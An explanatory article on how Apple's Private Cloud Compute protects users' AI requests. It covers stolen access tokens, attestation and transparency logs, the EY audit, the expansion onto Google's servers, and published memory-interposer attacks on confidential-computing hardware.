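The researchers loaded another Mac's tokens onto one that Apple had temporarily barred for overuse. The barred Mac regained access immediately, and all its usage counted against the other Mac's owner. Once her allowance ran out, the owner would see a message that Apple Intelligence was "currently not available", which looks like an ordinary outage. She had no way to cancel the stolen tokens, and Apple could not trace the thief because it had hidden its users' identities from its own servers.

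Stealing a TGT doesn't expose any requests by itself, but the thief would know which user it belonged to, which Apple does not. If he also controlled a node, he could recognize that user's requests when the node decrypted them. An attacker who has already put malware on the user's Mac probably has easier ways to read her notes.

In macOS 26.2, Apple moved the tokens to storage that only software with special permission from Apple is supposed to open. Zhou and colleagues found that this made theft harder but did not rule it out, and Apple told them it was working on further patches. Zhou's team also suggested replacing the TGT-signing keys every few hours instead of every few days, which would shorten the time a thief could use a stolen TGT and the time a node could recognize the same device.

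### What anonymity leaves in the request

Some features require part of the system to link requests to each other. For example, an assistant needs the previous question to answer "and what if I skip the wine?" The contents page of Apple's security guide, in a July 2026 copy on ConductAtlas, lists a Multi-Turn Agent that handles conversations over a persistent connection with "bounded cross-request state". The page does not give the limits on that state. Dittmar and colleagues tested PCC's answers between December 2025 and early March 2026, but their chat program deliberately sent each question without the earlier ones, so their results provide little evidence about this feature.

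Even a single request may reveal who sent it to anyone who manages to read its text, although the tokens and the relay can keep the sender's name out of the metadata. Trail of Bits pointed out that Apple can strip identifying details from the metadata but has virtually no way to filter all of them out of the text that goes to the model. The woman's phone attaches messages to her sister, which may contain both their names, and notes that may mention her doctor or pharmacy. Removing the names would not necessarily hide her identity, because someone who knows her may recognize an unusual combination of drugs, dates and places.

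## How a device checks the server's software, and what the check cannot show

Deleting the woman's question and keeping administrators out both depend on the node running the software Apple has described. Someone who controls the servers could install a version that keeps every prompt. So before her phone sends anything, it checks what software each node is running, and it withholds the question from any node that fails the check.

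The check gives good evidence of which software a node is running, but people have to read that software's code to judge whether it protects the user.

### The four steps

The check relies on attestation, which is a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of the measurements of the software a machine is running. On iPhones and Macs, Dittmar and colleagues found, a background program called privatecloudcomputed does the checking. In Apple's description, the process comes to four steps:

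1. The phone checks the node's certificate. Apple issues one for keys rooted in the node's Secure Enclave, and only after the machine has passed the hardware checks.
2. The phone checks the node's attestation, which contains the measurements of all the code on the node.
3. The phone looks for those measurements in the transparency log, a public, append-only record of approved software measurements from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.
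4. If the measurements match a listed release, the phone releases the key to the question. It has encrypted the question with a key of its own, and it now encrypts that key so that only the nodes that passed can recover it.

A node that fails may still receive the encrypted package, but it can't open it.

If an intruder who controls the load balancer sends the phone to their own machine, the phone rejects it at the first step because it has no certificate from Apple. If an Apple engineer puts an unlisted build on a genuine node, the certificate and the signature on the measurements are both valid, but the phone still rejects the node because the measurements match nothing in the log.

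An attacker might also try to send the phone a clean node's attestation with a tampered node's encryption key. The attestation must therefore cover the key as well as the software. Apple explains in a support document about its customer devices that the Secure Enclave does not produce an attestation for a key that it cannot itself unlock, so the key and the software measurements must belong to the same chip.

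### Why a secret build is hard to hide

Apple compares its log to the one it uses for iMessage, which helps users confirm they have the right encryption keys for their contacts. Such logs usually use a Merkle tree, which summarizes a long list in one hash.

Suppose the log contains four releases with the hashes a, b, c and d. The operator hashes a and b together to get p, and c and d to get q. It then hashes p and q to get the root hash, which it signs. To prove that the third release is in the log, the operator sends d and p to the phone. The phone already has c from the node's attestation, so it can compute q from c and d, then the root from p and q. It compares the result with the signed root. In a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes.

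Changing or deleting any entry changes the root. Anyone who saved an old root can ask the operator to show that the new log contains everything in the old one, which the operator can't do if an entry is missing.

Suppose a government orders Apple to copy the woman's question about her sedative. Apple could write and sign a build that does this, but her phone won't send the question to a node running that build until Apple puts the build's measurement in the public log, where it has to stay. Apple has also promised to publish the software itself. Because Apple can't tell which requests are hers when it routes them, it would have to install the build on a large share of its nodes to be confident of catching the question. Those nodes would also handle a great many other people's requests.

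This deters secret builds but does not prevent them. A log entry contains a hash, which does not reveal what the program does. Apple's deadline for publishing the software is 90 days after the entry appears, or when "relevant software updates are available", if that is sooner. PCC's operating system shares much of its code with iOS, so Apple may reasonably want to fix a flaw on iPhones before it publishes a server build that would reveal it. But a malicious build could run for almost three months before outsiders could examine it, and someone else might have her question on the first day.

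Apple calls its promise to publish its server software an enforceable guarantee, because phones will send requests only to nodes running software on the public list. This check enforces the listing but can't enforce publication of the software images, since phones accept a release that researchers may not receive for another 90 days. If Apple missed the deadline, outsiders would notice an entry with no matching software, but phones would already have been sending requests to nodes running that release.

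A dishonest operator could also keep two versions of the log, one for a particular user's phone and one for everyone else. Apple's rules for website certificate logs, which are separate from the PCC log, forbid showing conflicting views to different parties. A researcher who checks the PCC log for consistency verifies only the version he received. To expose a second version, someone would have to compare his copy with what that user's phone saw.

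### What researchers and users can inspect

Apple publishes every production build of PCC's software, including the operating system and the applications. Researchers can hash what they download and compare the result with the log to confirm that they are studying the software that phones will accept.

They can run that software in the VRE, which works on any Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. According to Apple, the VRE's tools can list the releases, check the log's consistency, start a release in a virtual machine, and send it prompts. Researchers can also modify the software and pause it to inspect it, which nobody is supposed to be able to do on a live node. The VRE includes a virtual Secure Enclave, which Apple had never offered researchers before.

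The VRE differs from a live node in two ways that matter. Apple had to adapt the boot process and the kernel, the core of the operating system, to run in a virtual machine. The VRE also comes with demonstration models, so researchers can watch the software handle a prompt but learn little about the model that would answer the woman.

Apple has released source code for only some components. One is CloudAttestation, which creates and checks a node's attestations. Another is Thimble, which includes the program on the phone that carries out the four steps. The released code therefore covers both sides of the check, which is where outsiders most need it.

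Apple also pays people who report flaws. Its 2024 list of rewards offered $100,000 for a way to run unattested code (code that the measurements do not cover) on a node, and $250,000 for a remote attack that obtains a user's request data. These are large sums for academic researchers, but a government or criminal group might pay more for a working attack and would not tell Apple about it.

Dittmar and colleagues write that users can review transparency logs on their own devices to check the status of the cloud software. But the woman's phone does not tell her when it uses PCC, so she would have to know that these records exist and look for them, and she would understand little of them without help. If she passed them to a researcher, he could compare them with the public log. That comparison might also reveal that an operator had shown her phone a different version of the log.

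### The argument from verification

Put as an argument, the case for trusting PCC goes like this:

1. The node runs software that is in the log.
2. Someone has inspected that software.
3. An inspection would reveal any breach of Apple's promises.
4. Therefore, the woman's data is safe.

The phone checks only the first premise. The other two depend on what people outside Apple do with the material they receive, and the phone accepts a new release whether or not anyone has looked at it. Apple could also make phones wait for an independent reviewer's signature. That would delay urgent security fixes, and users would have to trust the reviewer.

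### Does the node run the logged software?

The first premise is only as reliable as the signature on the attestation. Trail of Bits argued in June 2024 that attestation would give users limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys".

The private keys are supposed to stay inside each node's Secure Enclave, where Apple cannot read them. But Apple designs the enclave and decides which keys receive certificates. If it certified a key that it held on an ordinary computer, it could use that key to sign a false statement that the computer was running the published release. A user's phone would find a valid certificate and a matching release in the log, then encrypt the user's question to a computer that could do anything with it. Researchers could not detect this by studying the published release, because the computer could be running different software.

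As a safeguard, Apple issues certificates through a formal procedure it calls a ceremony. The accounting firm EY examined the controls around it in a SOC 3 audit, whose report gives the auditor's opinion but doesn't list the individual tests. According to the description Apple supplied for the audit, people from three separate teams must take part in each ceremony, which may cover thousands of nodes. A node must pass five checks, and the ceremony software compares its measurements with the log. The signing keys stay offline in dedicated devices. Another control is meant to detect certificates issued outside a ceremony, which would defeat the phone's check.

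In a report signed in February 2026, EY concluded that the controls were effective from July 31, 2024 to July 31, 2025. The report is useful evidence that Apple followed its own procedure, because EY had access that no outside researcher has. The report also makes a secret certificate less likely, because several teams would have to cooperate or someone would have to deceive them.

The audit leaves out a good deal:

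- EY gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services.
- It does not cover users' devices, including the program on the phone that checks the attestations.
- Apple rents space for some of its servers from Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC. EY did not examine whether those companies' physical security worked. Apple reviews their own audit reports once a year.

EY also wrote the report for Apple, enterprise customers and members of Apple's security research program. A notice at the front says other readers may not rely on it, and that group includes nearly everyone whose requests PCC handles. EY's later audit, *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), has nearly the same scope. Both audits describe nodes built on Apple chips, and neither covers the servers in Google's data centers.

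A second weakness in the first premise is that settings can change what logged software does. The settings file that Selmanaj planted did not show up in the node's attestation. The node was still running logged software, as the premise requires, but the software was no longer doing what Apple intended.

The check also depends on the phone's software, which Apple writes too. An iOS update could in principle skip the lookup in the log. Dittmar and colleagues found that devices follow the published protocol, but only in the versions they examined. For other versions, users have to trust Apple, as they do for everything else on their phones.

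### Has anyone inspected it?

When Apple announced PCC, Matthew Green wrote in a thread on X that it was unclear which parts of the system, and which of its machine-learning code and programs, Apple would release for audit. Trail of Bits, which reported Green's comments, also warned that Apple was "notoriously secretive".

Apple has since answered much of that objection by publishing the images, the VRE and some source code. Selmanaj used these materials to attack the boot software, and Zhou and colleagues traced a skipped token check to a setting in the published code. Apple gave outside auditors and selected researchers access to the tools before opening them to everyone.

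Dittmar and colleagues (2026) describe two remaining obstacles. The first is that Apple's compiled programs have no symbols, the names programmers give to functions and data. A researcher therefore can't go straight to a function with a name like "deleteRequest", and instead has to work out what each of thousands of unnamed blocks of machine instructions does.

The second obstacle is that researchers cannot reproduce Apple's builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the source code gets a bit-for-bit identical program. With a reproducible build, researchers could read the source, compile it, hash the result and look for that hash in the log. A match would prove that the source they read produced the program running on the node. They can't get this proof for PCC, partly because Apple has not released all the source.

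The team worked mostly on the software on users' devices, but the problem with source code applies to the servers as well. Both obstacles make inspection slower and more expensive, so fewer people do it. Inspection is still possible, because the nodes run the published programs and a skilled person can analyze a program without its source.

Apple also keeps changing the software. Researchers who study one release carefully learn little about the next, which may contain different code, and the woman's phone will accept the new release as soon as it is in the log. The second premise is therefore true of some components in some releases, but it would be optimistic to assume it of every program that handles her question.

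### Would an inspection reveal a breach?

Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a node to delete a request, so the software has to do it. An inspector must therefore show that no part of the software keeps a copy, which is much harder than finding one function that deletes the request.

Apple has given inspectors less to search than they would have on an ordinary server. According to Apple's description in the EY audit, a node enters a Restricted Execution Mode before it handles user data, and can then run only processes that Apple has written a policy for. An inspector can therefore concentrate on the programs that receive user data and the ways data can leave the node.

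But Apple's engineers missed the flaw in darwin-init even though they had the source code, the symbols and good reason to find it. A deliberate breach might be harder to spot than a mistake if its author disguised it as ordinary code.

### Two programs and 27 photographs

In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a demonstration of how little the phone's check reveals about what a program does. They studied Apple Reference Image, a system announced in September 2026 for proving that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The camera sensor signs the raw image, and the phone sends it to PCC, where a program checks the signatures, converts the raw data to a JPEG and has the result signed.

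PCC has to decrypt the photograph to do this. Husain and Nguyen asked whether the attestation and the log could rule out a program that did the job correctly and also learned from the photograph.

They could not test this on Apple's servers, which run only Apple's software, so they built a small imitation on their own computer, with two servers and a client that simulated the phone. A signing key stood in for the secure hardware, and a signed Merkle tree stood in for the transparency log. The client accepted a server only if the attestation was valid and the server's measurement was in the log.

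One server resized and re-encoded each photograph, returned it and kept nothing. The other also resized, re-encoded and returned the photographs, but it ran one step of training on a small copy of each one and saved part of the result. The researchers put the measurements of both programs in the log.

The researchers sent 27 public-domain photographs to each server. Both servers passed every check, and the JPEGs they returned were identical byte for byte. When the researchers removed the second program from the log, the client rejected it, so the check was working as designed.

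The second server saved a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust a model's parameters to improve its result on an example. A gradient does not look like a photograph, but the researchers could recover the picture from it with one division per number.

To see why, take a single unit in the first layer of a simple neural network. It multiplies each pixel value x by a weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b, called the bias:

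z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A small increase in the bias raises z by the same amount, while the same increase in the first weight raises z by x₁ times that amount. The gradient for each weight is therefore the gradient for the bias multiplied by the matching pixel, so dividing the weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives the pixel.

Suppose three pixels have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the gradient for the bias is 4. The gradients for the weights are then 0.8, 2.0 and 3.6. Anyone who has all four gradients can recover the pixels by dividing the weight gradients by 4.

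The server trained on copies of the photographs measuring 64 by 64 pixels. With three color values per pixel, each copy contains 12,288 numbers, or about 48 kilobytes at 4 bytes per number. Husain and Nguyen rebuilt all 27 copies from the saved gradients, with a maximum error of 0.00000006 per pixel value, which they attribute to rounding. Saving the gradients was therefore practically equivalent to saving a thumbnail of every photograph.

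The extra work was also hard to notice. Across five runs, the second server's typical response took between 0 and 2.1 milliseconds longer. A client that measured response times very precisely might detect the difference, but the modeled check does not include timing.

Husain and Nguyen did not run Apple's software, even in the VRE, and they say they are not claiming that Apple trains on these photographs. They chose the simple network because it makes exact recovery possible. Recovering the input from many other networks would be harder, and nobody could recover the full-size photograph from the 48 kilobytes. Keeping enough data to rebuild a full-size picture took about 16 times as much space as the JPEG. They tested only photographs, so the experiment does not show how well someone could recover text like the woman's question.

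The researchers approved both programs, so a client that checks only whether a program is approved was bound to accept both. The experiment is still useful as a concrete example of how attestation identifies a program, while people have to infer the program's behavior from its identity. Husain and Nguyen trace this distinction to a 2004 paper by Haldar, Chandra and Franz, so it is a known limit of the technique and not a flaw peculiar to Apple.

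### Can inspection catch such a program?

Apple's defenders can reasonably reply that the two programs returned identical pictures but had different code and different measurements. If Apple ran the second program on its nodes, it would have to publish it, and researchers could inspect the code. A competent researcher who found code that computes gradients would ask what it was for, because it has no obvious place in a program for developing photographs.

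The second program would also be harder to use on a real node than in the imitation, where it wrote its gradients to disk. A PCC node loses the keys to its storage when the Secure Enclave reboots, so the gradients would have to leave the node to be of any use. The code that sent them out would be in the published software too.

Husain and Nguyen accept that researchers can inspect the programs but argue that a reviewer also has to examine the settings, the model's parameters, and everything the software can store or send. The parameters are the hardest part, because a model can respond to particular inputs in complicated ways, and its parameters contain no code that a person could read. But parameters can't write a file or open a connection on their own, so a model that misused the woman's question would still need software that let it pass the information to someone.

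The reply therefore works well against crude copying but less well against a leak hidden in a setting or in an output that looks legitimate. According to Husain and Nguyen, Apple's privacy notice for Reference Image says that PCC sends sensor identifiers and some of the photograph's metadata to Apple, but not the raw photograph. An inspector would have to distinguish this permitted traffic from any extra data hidden in it.

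They recommend that Apple forbid the program from computing or keeping gradients and similar data, give it only temporary memory, and block outgoing connections except those auditors have approved. These restrictions would make the third premise easier to defend, because checking that the operating system gives a large program nowhere to put a copy of a photograph is easier than proving that the program never misuses it, which is very difficult. PCC's sandboxing and log filter already partly restrict where the program can put a copy.

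The three premises support the conclusion that if Apple used a logged release to keep the woman's question, the evidence would be public and a capable person could find it. They do not establish that her data is safe. The risk of discovery gives Apple a strong reason not to keep the question, but someone might not find the evidence until months after she asked.

### Google's version at launch

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, and relied much more than Apple did on an invited audit to show that the service could be trusted. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) at NCC Group, a security firm that Google hired, reports the results. Ten of the firm's consultants spent 100 person-days on the project and found eleven problems, none of which they rated above medium risk.

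Google published hashes of its server programs but not the programs themselves. An outsider could see that a program had changed, but not what the program did. Anderson and colleagues write that, at that stage, only Google and auditors it gave internal access to could verify whether someone had compromised the system.

The phone also did less of the checking than an iPhone, which checks the server's attestation itself. It trusted a public key built into its software, and one of Google's internal systems held the matching private key. That system would decrypt a request for a server only if Borg Prime, which manages the programs on Google's network, had approved the server after checking its attestation. Anderson and colleagues explain that Google could read requests by having Borg Prime approve a modified server. They concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposure "unless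 Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

An advantage of the invited audit was that the consultants read the complete source code of the server that receives users' requests, whereas most of what Apple publishes is compiled. But they had to take some things on trust. To confirm that crashing programs did not save their memory, they watched a Google employee demonstrate it over a shared screen, and they only lightly reviewed more than 370 connections to other Google services.

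Such an audit may well be better at catching honest mistakes in the parts it covers than publishing compiled programs and relying on someone to read them. Apple's approach is stronger against a company that intends to deceive its users, because Apple does not choose who inspects the programs. Google said it planned to move closer to Apple's approach by letting outside experts inspect its attestations and by paying people who find flaws, so it may now offer more than it did at launch.

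Anderson and colleagues also warn that whoever designs and builds the hardware that processes readable data could add a hidden way to extract it. This warning applies to both companies.

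## Running Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

Until June 2026, Apple ran PCC only on servers with its own chips. It then announced that some requests would go to servers in Google's data centers with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. If the woman's question about her sedative goes to one of these servers, the privacy of her notes depends on hardware that Apple neither designed nor owns.

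### What Apple announced

Apple built its newest models, from the small ones on the phone to the largest on the server, using the technologies behind Google's Gemini models. Apple says it turned to Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks, which it describes as complex reasoning and agentic tool use, where a model operates other software to complete a job in several steps. PCC also continues to run on Apple silicon. In the same announcement, Apple says that its silicon "continues to power the most demanding Apple Intelligence features", so it is unclear from the announcement how work is divided between the two systems.

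A press report, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026), describes a custom model with 1.2 trillion parameters running on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. Apple's post doesn't include these details. The model would be about 400 times the size of Apple's 3-billion-parameter phone model. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it would need 600 gigabytes of memory, far more than one GPU has, so Google's servers would have to split the model across several GPUs and pass the woman's data between them.

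InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* traces the arrangement to a multi-year agreement Apple and Google signed in January 2026. It quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who argues that Apple needed Google's models and then had to find a way to run them without ruining its reputation for privacy. He may well be right about the motive, but it doesn't affect whether the engineering works.

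### What each part protects

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. On an Apple silicon node, nearly all of it comes from Apple. The node has one operating system, and Apple keeps intruders out mainly by limiting what that system can run.

A cloud server usually has more layers, because the cloud company runs a host operating system and a hypervisor, which is software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines. Each customer's programs run in a virtual machine, and the hypervisor can normally read everything in it. Hardware features called confidential computing isolate and encrypt a workload so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

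Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host and hypervisor never have, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. The data is readable only inside the processor, while the processor is working on it. TDX also produces a signed measurement of the software the virtual machine started with.

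TDX alone would leave the woman's question exposed on its way to the GPU. NVIDIA Confidential Computing extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts its connection to the processor. A very large model needs several GPUs, and NVIDIA Confidential Computing also encrypts the links between them. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, these links can join up to eight B200s. NVIDIA builds a unique private signing key into each GPU at the factory, and no software can read it.

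Google's Titan chip protects an earlier stage by helping ensure that the server starts with the right code on the right hardware. If someone replaced the startup code, they could control everything that loads afterwards. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Titan as the server's hardware root of trust, meaning a component that the other checks rely on and that nothing beneath it can check.

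| Job | PCC on Apple silicon | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the code that starts the server | Secure Boot in Apple's chip | Google's Titan chip |
| Keeping other software away from a request | Apple's restricted operating system | Intel TDX, plus restrictions on the host software |
| Protecting data during the model's arithmetic | The GPU in Apple's chip and the software around it | NVIDIA Confidential Computing |
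| Holding the decryption keys | Secure Enclave | A separate confidential virtual machine |
| Vouching for the software | Keys in the Secure Enclave, which Apple certifies | For critical components, at least two vendors' roots of trust |
| Approving the software | Apple | Apple |
| Running the data center | Apple, partly in rented space | Google |

NVIDIA's hardware has one small advantage over Apple's here, since it was not vulnerable to LeftoverLocals, the flaw in GPU memory.

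### What Apple added

An ordinary confidential computing customer treats the host software as hostile and trusts the hardware to keep it out. Apple decided that this was not enough, partly because of side channels. For example, a research tool called TDXRay runs on the host and monitors an Intel TDX virtual machine from outside. It cannot decrypt the virtual machine's memory, but according to *TDXRay*, a notice from Intel's main competitor, AMD, it can trace which parts are used. These patterns sometimes reveal what a program is doing.

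Apple therefore counts the whole software stack as trusted, from the firmware and the host operating system to the program that runs the model. It promises to publish all of this software and extends the ban on privileged access to every layer. An attacker must get something like TDXRay past the checks on the host software before running it on a PCC server. Apple and Google also built an open-source host stack for the purpose, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla. Researchers could read that part's source code.

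Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. The ledger is meant to counter supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a server or replaces it before it enters service. A computer missing from the ledger should not be able to pass as a PCC node. InfoQ goes further, saying that Apple tracks every physical component independently of Google's own attestation. In its announcement, Apple doesn't say who records the hardware or how they inspect it, and it mentions no equivalent of the imaging and tamper switches it uses on its own servers. Without similar protections, a ledger could identify a server but not reveal that someone had opened it after it was recorded.

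On Google Cloud, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that an attacker could use to extract user data. Someone who had stolen Intel's signing keys would still have to get past a second company's hardware, whereas forging an attestation on an Apple silicon node takes only a key that Apple has certified.

The keys that decrypt requests are kept in their own confidential virtual machine, which receives no input from outside. If an infected phone sent a request that hijacked the program reading it, the attacker would still be in a different virtual machine from the keys. This design imitates the Secure Enclave but is probably weaker. The enclave is a separate processor, while the virtual machine presumably relies on TDX like the rest of the server, so an attack that defeats TDX might also reach the keys.

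Finally, iPhones trust only PCC software that Apple has cryptographically approved, so Google can't substitute its own version, which it could do in Private AI Compute at launch. The protection against Apple itself approving bad software is still that Apple publishes the software.

### More vendors to trust

Whether the extra companies make the woman's data safer depends on whether an attacker needs flaws in more than one company's hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that Intel, NVIDIA and Google each had a 5% chance of a serious hardware flaw in a given year, and that the flaws were independent. If an attacker needed flaws in two particular vendors' hardware, the chance of both occurring that year would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. If a flaw in any one of the three were enough, the chance would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 1 in 7.

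Forging an attestation is closer to the first case, because two vendors have to vouch for the critical components. Reading data during processing is closer to the second. The woman's question is readable inside both the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU, so a flaw that let an attacker read either one could expose it even if every signature were genuine. InfoQ's statement that compromising a single vendor is not sufficient "to break the verification chain" is a fair reading of Apple's promise for the critical components, but it is about verification, not the secrecy of the data.

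In February 2026, Google Cloud reported one such flaw in its release notes, a vulnerability in TDX firmware, and said that a fix was under way.

Under the new arrangement, Apple could not by itself forge an attestation from the Intel or NVIDIA chips, because it doesn't make them. This improves on Apple's own nodes. Trail of Bits had complained that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys on those. The improvement is limited because Apple still writes the software on the phone that decides which attestations to accept.

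Sandhu asked what would happen if Google had to comply with a government request that Apple would have fought in court. If the system works as Apple describes, an order for stored data would produce very little, because Google has nothing readable to hand over. An order to tamper with the servers would be more dangerous. Apple and Google have not disclosed which regions the servers are in, so outsiders can't tell which governments could issue such an order. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's forum, a developer asked how users could find out where PCC had processed a particular request. Apple's announcement describes no way for them to do so.

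### Attacks on the memory

Since September 2025, researchers have broken this class of hardware several times by placing an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. They can do this because the memory modules in a typical server are removable. Confidential computing is supposed to prevent such attacks from working by encrypting all data that leaves the processor.

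| Attack | What it broke | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, on older DDR4 memory | Limited physical access to the motherboard |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on current DDR5 memory; also passed NVIDIA's attestation without its protections | Physical access to the memory and control of the operating system |
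| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX, Intel Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 memory | One brief visit to the server and control of its host software |

(SGX is Intel's older technology, which protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines. SEV and SEV-SNP are AMD's counterparts to TDX.)

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. It mattered mostly as a warning, because it did not involve TDX and its technique does not work on newer memory. KU Leuven says that the device used in the attack cost less than 50 euros and that the attack leaves no trace.

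*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to PCC because its attack works against TDX on current servers. TDX's encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same memory location always encrypts to the same result. An observer who can't decrypt the memory can still recognize repeats and use them to infer the data. The researchers used this to extract an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine, with equipment costing under $1,000. They could then sign false attestations for any computer, including one with no protection at all. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run GPU workloads that appeared to be confidential but were not.

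DDRop exploits another weakness, which is that TDX can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is up to date, so old data still decrypts correctly. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device from $159 of parts that drops selected memory updates without the server detecting it. By controlling which old data the processor used, they read the private memory of another virtual machine on the same server. They also gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, so it passed attestation while running any software they chose. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the team claims to be the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

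TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity checks, which would have stopped the researchers from reading the other machine's memory but not from forging the attestation. Apple didn't say in its announcement which mode PCC uses.

Intel does not regard these attacks as failures of its product. Responding to Battering RAM and a related attack, Intel said its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against people with physical access and doesn't stop them from replaying old data. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks are out of scope, and listed three recent generations of its server processors among those affected. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated that an update can't repair the encryption in existing chips. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that DDRop has no simple software fix either,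 and that Intel and AMD both consider it outside their threat models.

This position is reasonable for a company that wants protection from other customers on the same server and trusts the data center's guards. It suits PCC much less well, because Apple promises that the woman won't have to trust the people running the data center, who in this case work for Google.

### How well Apple's measures answer the attacks

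Suppose a criminal buys a secondhand Intel server, extracts its attestation key as Chuang's team did, and uses the key to present an unprotected computer as a PCC node. The hardware ledger should stop him, because his server isn't listed in it. Chuang and colleagues recommend this kind of defense, suggesting that users accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. Intel likewise says that server owners can identify which servers they control.

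The ledger helps less if the attacker steals the key from a listed server. The second root of trust then becomes the main obstacle, but the trick with NVIDIA's attestation suggests a way past it. Two signatures prove little if one comes from the attacker's computer and the other from an uncompromised server elsewhere. Apple needs to confirm that both come from the same machine, and the ledger could help if it records which processor and GPUs belong together. The announcement doesn't say whether it does.

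SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related problem in software. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden examined attested TLS, a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection, and found that a client could check a legitimate server but still encrypt its data to a malicious one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. The article does not mention PCC, and the same attack may not work there, because phones encrypt each PCC request to a key covered by the node's attestation.

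The ledger helps less against DDRop, because the server under attack is genuine and correctly listed. De Meulemeester and colleagues assume an attacker who already controls the hypervisor and the startup code. Apple's better defense is to include both in the attested software on a PCC server. If Titan or another root of trust outside Intel's control attests to them, a modified hypervisor should fail the phone's check. The attacker would then need physical access to the server and either a flaw in the approved host software or a way around Titan. That is considerably more protection than TDX alone provides, though it depends on details that Apple's announcement leaves out.

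The defense is weakest against Google. Google makes Titan and controls the building, so it could send someone to install an interposer and might also be able to make Titan attest that a modified host is genuine. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering in transit and legal compulsion among the ways an attacker could reach the hardware. Intel and Google are separate companies, but their roots of trust are less independent when Google has physical possession of Intel's chips. Google would still have to get past NVIDIA's signature and Apple's ledger. There is no evidence that Google has attempted this, and a Google employee co-wrote DDRop.

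Non-targetability also limits the damage. An interposer affects one server, which would receive only a small, random share of requests if Apple spreads them as it does among its own nodes. A stolen attestation key could be worse, because the thief could use it on any number of computers unless Apple's checks tied it to the server it came from.

Apple acknowledges that its own chips are not immune to physical attack either. But Apple's Mac chips have memory in the same package as the processor, so there is no removable memory module for an attacker to put a board behind. If Apple's server chips are built the same way, which Apple has not said, this kind of attack would be considerably harder on them. On present evidence, someone with physical access would probably find a PCC node in Google's data center easier to attack than one running on Apple silicon.

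### What had arrived by autumn 2026

Apple said in June that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, but it did not list which protections were missing at the start. Requests sent to Google's servers during that period therefore had weaker protection than the complete system Apple described, though how much weaker is unknown.

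Apple also promised to publish all the programs, provide public research tools and give researchers access to live nodes in a special research mode. Access to live nodes would go beyond the VRE, which imitates a node. An updated Security Guide and details of the research program were due later in the year.

As of early October 2026, there was no clear public sign that Apple had delivered the programs, the live research nodes or the updated guide, or that the full protections were in place. Apple still had almost three months to keep its promises for the year. The programs are the most urgent because Apple's 90-day limit for publishing a release may also apply on Google Cloud. If it does, any release that phones accepted in mid-June was due by mid-September.

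Outside researchers have published little about the Google version. The boot flaw that Sentry announced at the end of July was found in tools that imitate Apple silicon nodes. The DDRop team tested the same type of Intel technology that PCC uses, but not a PCC server with Apple's additions. Nobody appears to have published a test of a live PCC node in Google's data centers, and researchers have little to test until they get the programs and access that Apple promised. For now, the woman's phone can check that Apple approved the software on one of these servers, but the public evidence about how well Apple's extra protections work comes almost entirely from Apple and Google.

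## Which requests leave the device, who decides, and how good the server model is

The protections on Apple's and Google's servers matter only for requests that leave the phone, and the user doesn't choose which ones do. Apple's software decides for Siri and Apple's other built-in features, and the developer decides for other apps.

### How the choice worked before the 2026 releases

Dittmar and colleagues traced how the device chooses between local models and PCC while reverse-engineering Apple's software. When a user asks for a summary in the Notes app, the request goes first to a background program on the device. The orchestration layer, mainly a program called modelmanagerd, then determines whether a local model can handle that type of request. If none can, the request goes to the program that checks the node's attestation and contacts PCC.

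The team tried Apple's features on macOS 15.4, a 2025 version of the Mac's operating system, and recorded which ones used PCC:

| Feature | Stayed on the Mac | Went to PCC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Tools, for editing text in many apps | Proofread; rewrite; make friendly, professional or concise | Summarize; create key points; make a list; make a table; follow a custom instruction |
| Mail | Automatic preview summaries | Summarize; Smart Reply |
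| Images | Image generation; custom emoji; photo cleanup | None |

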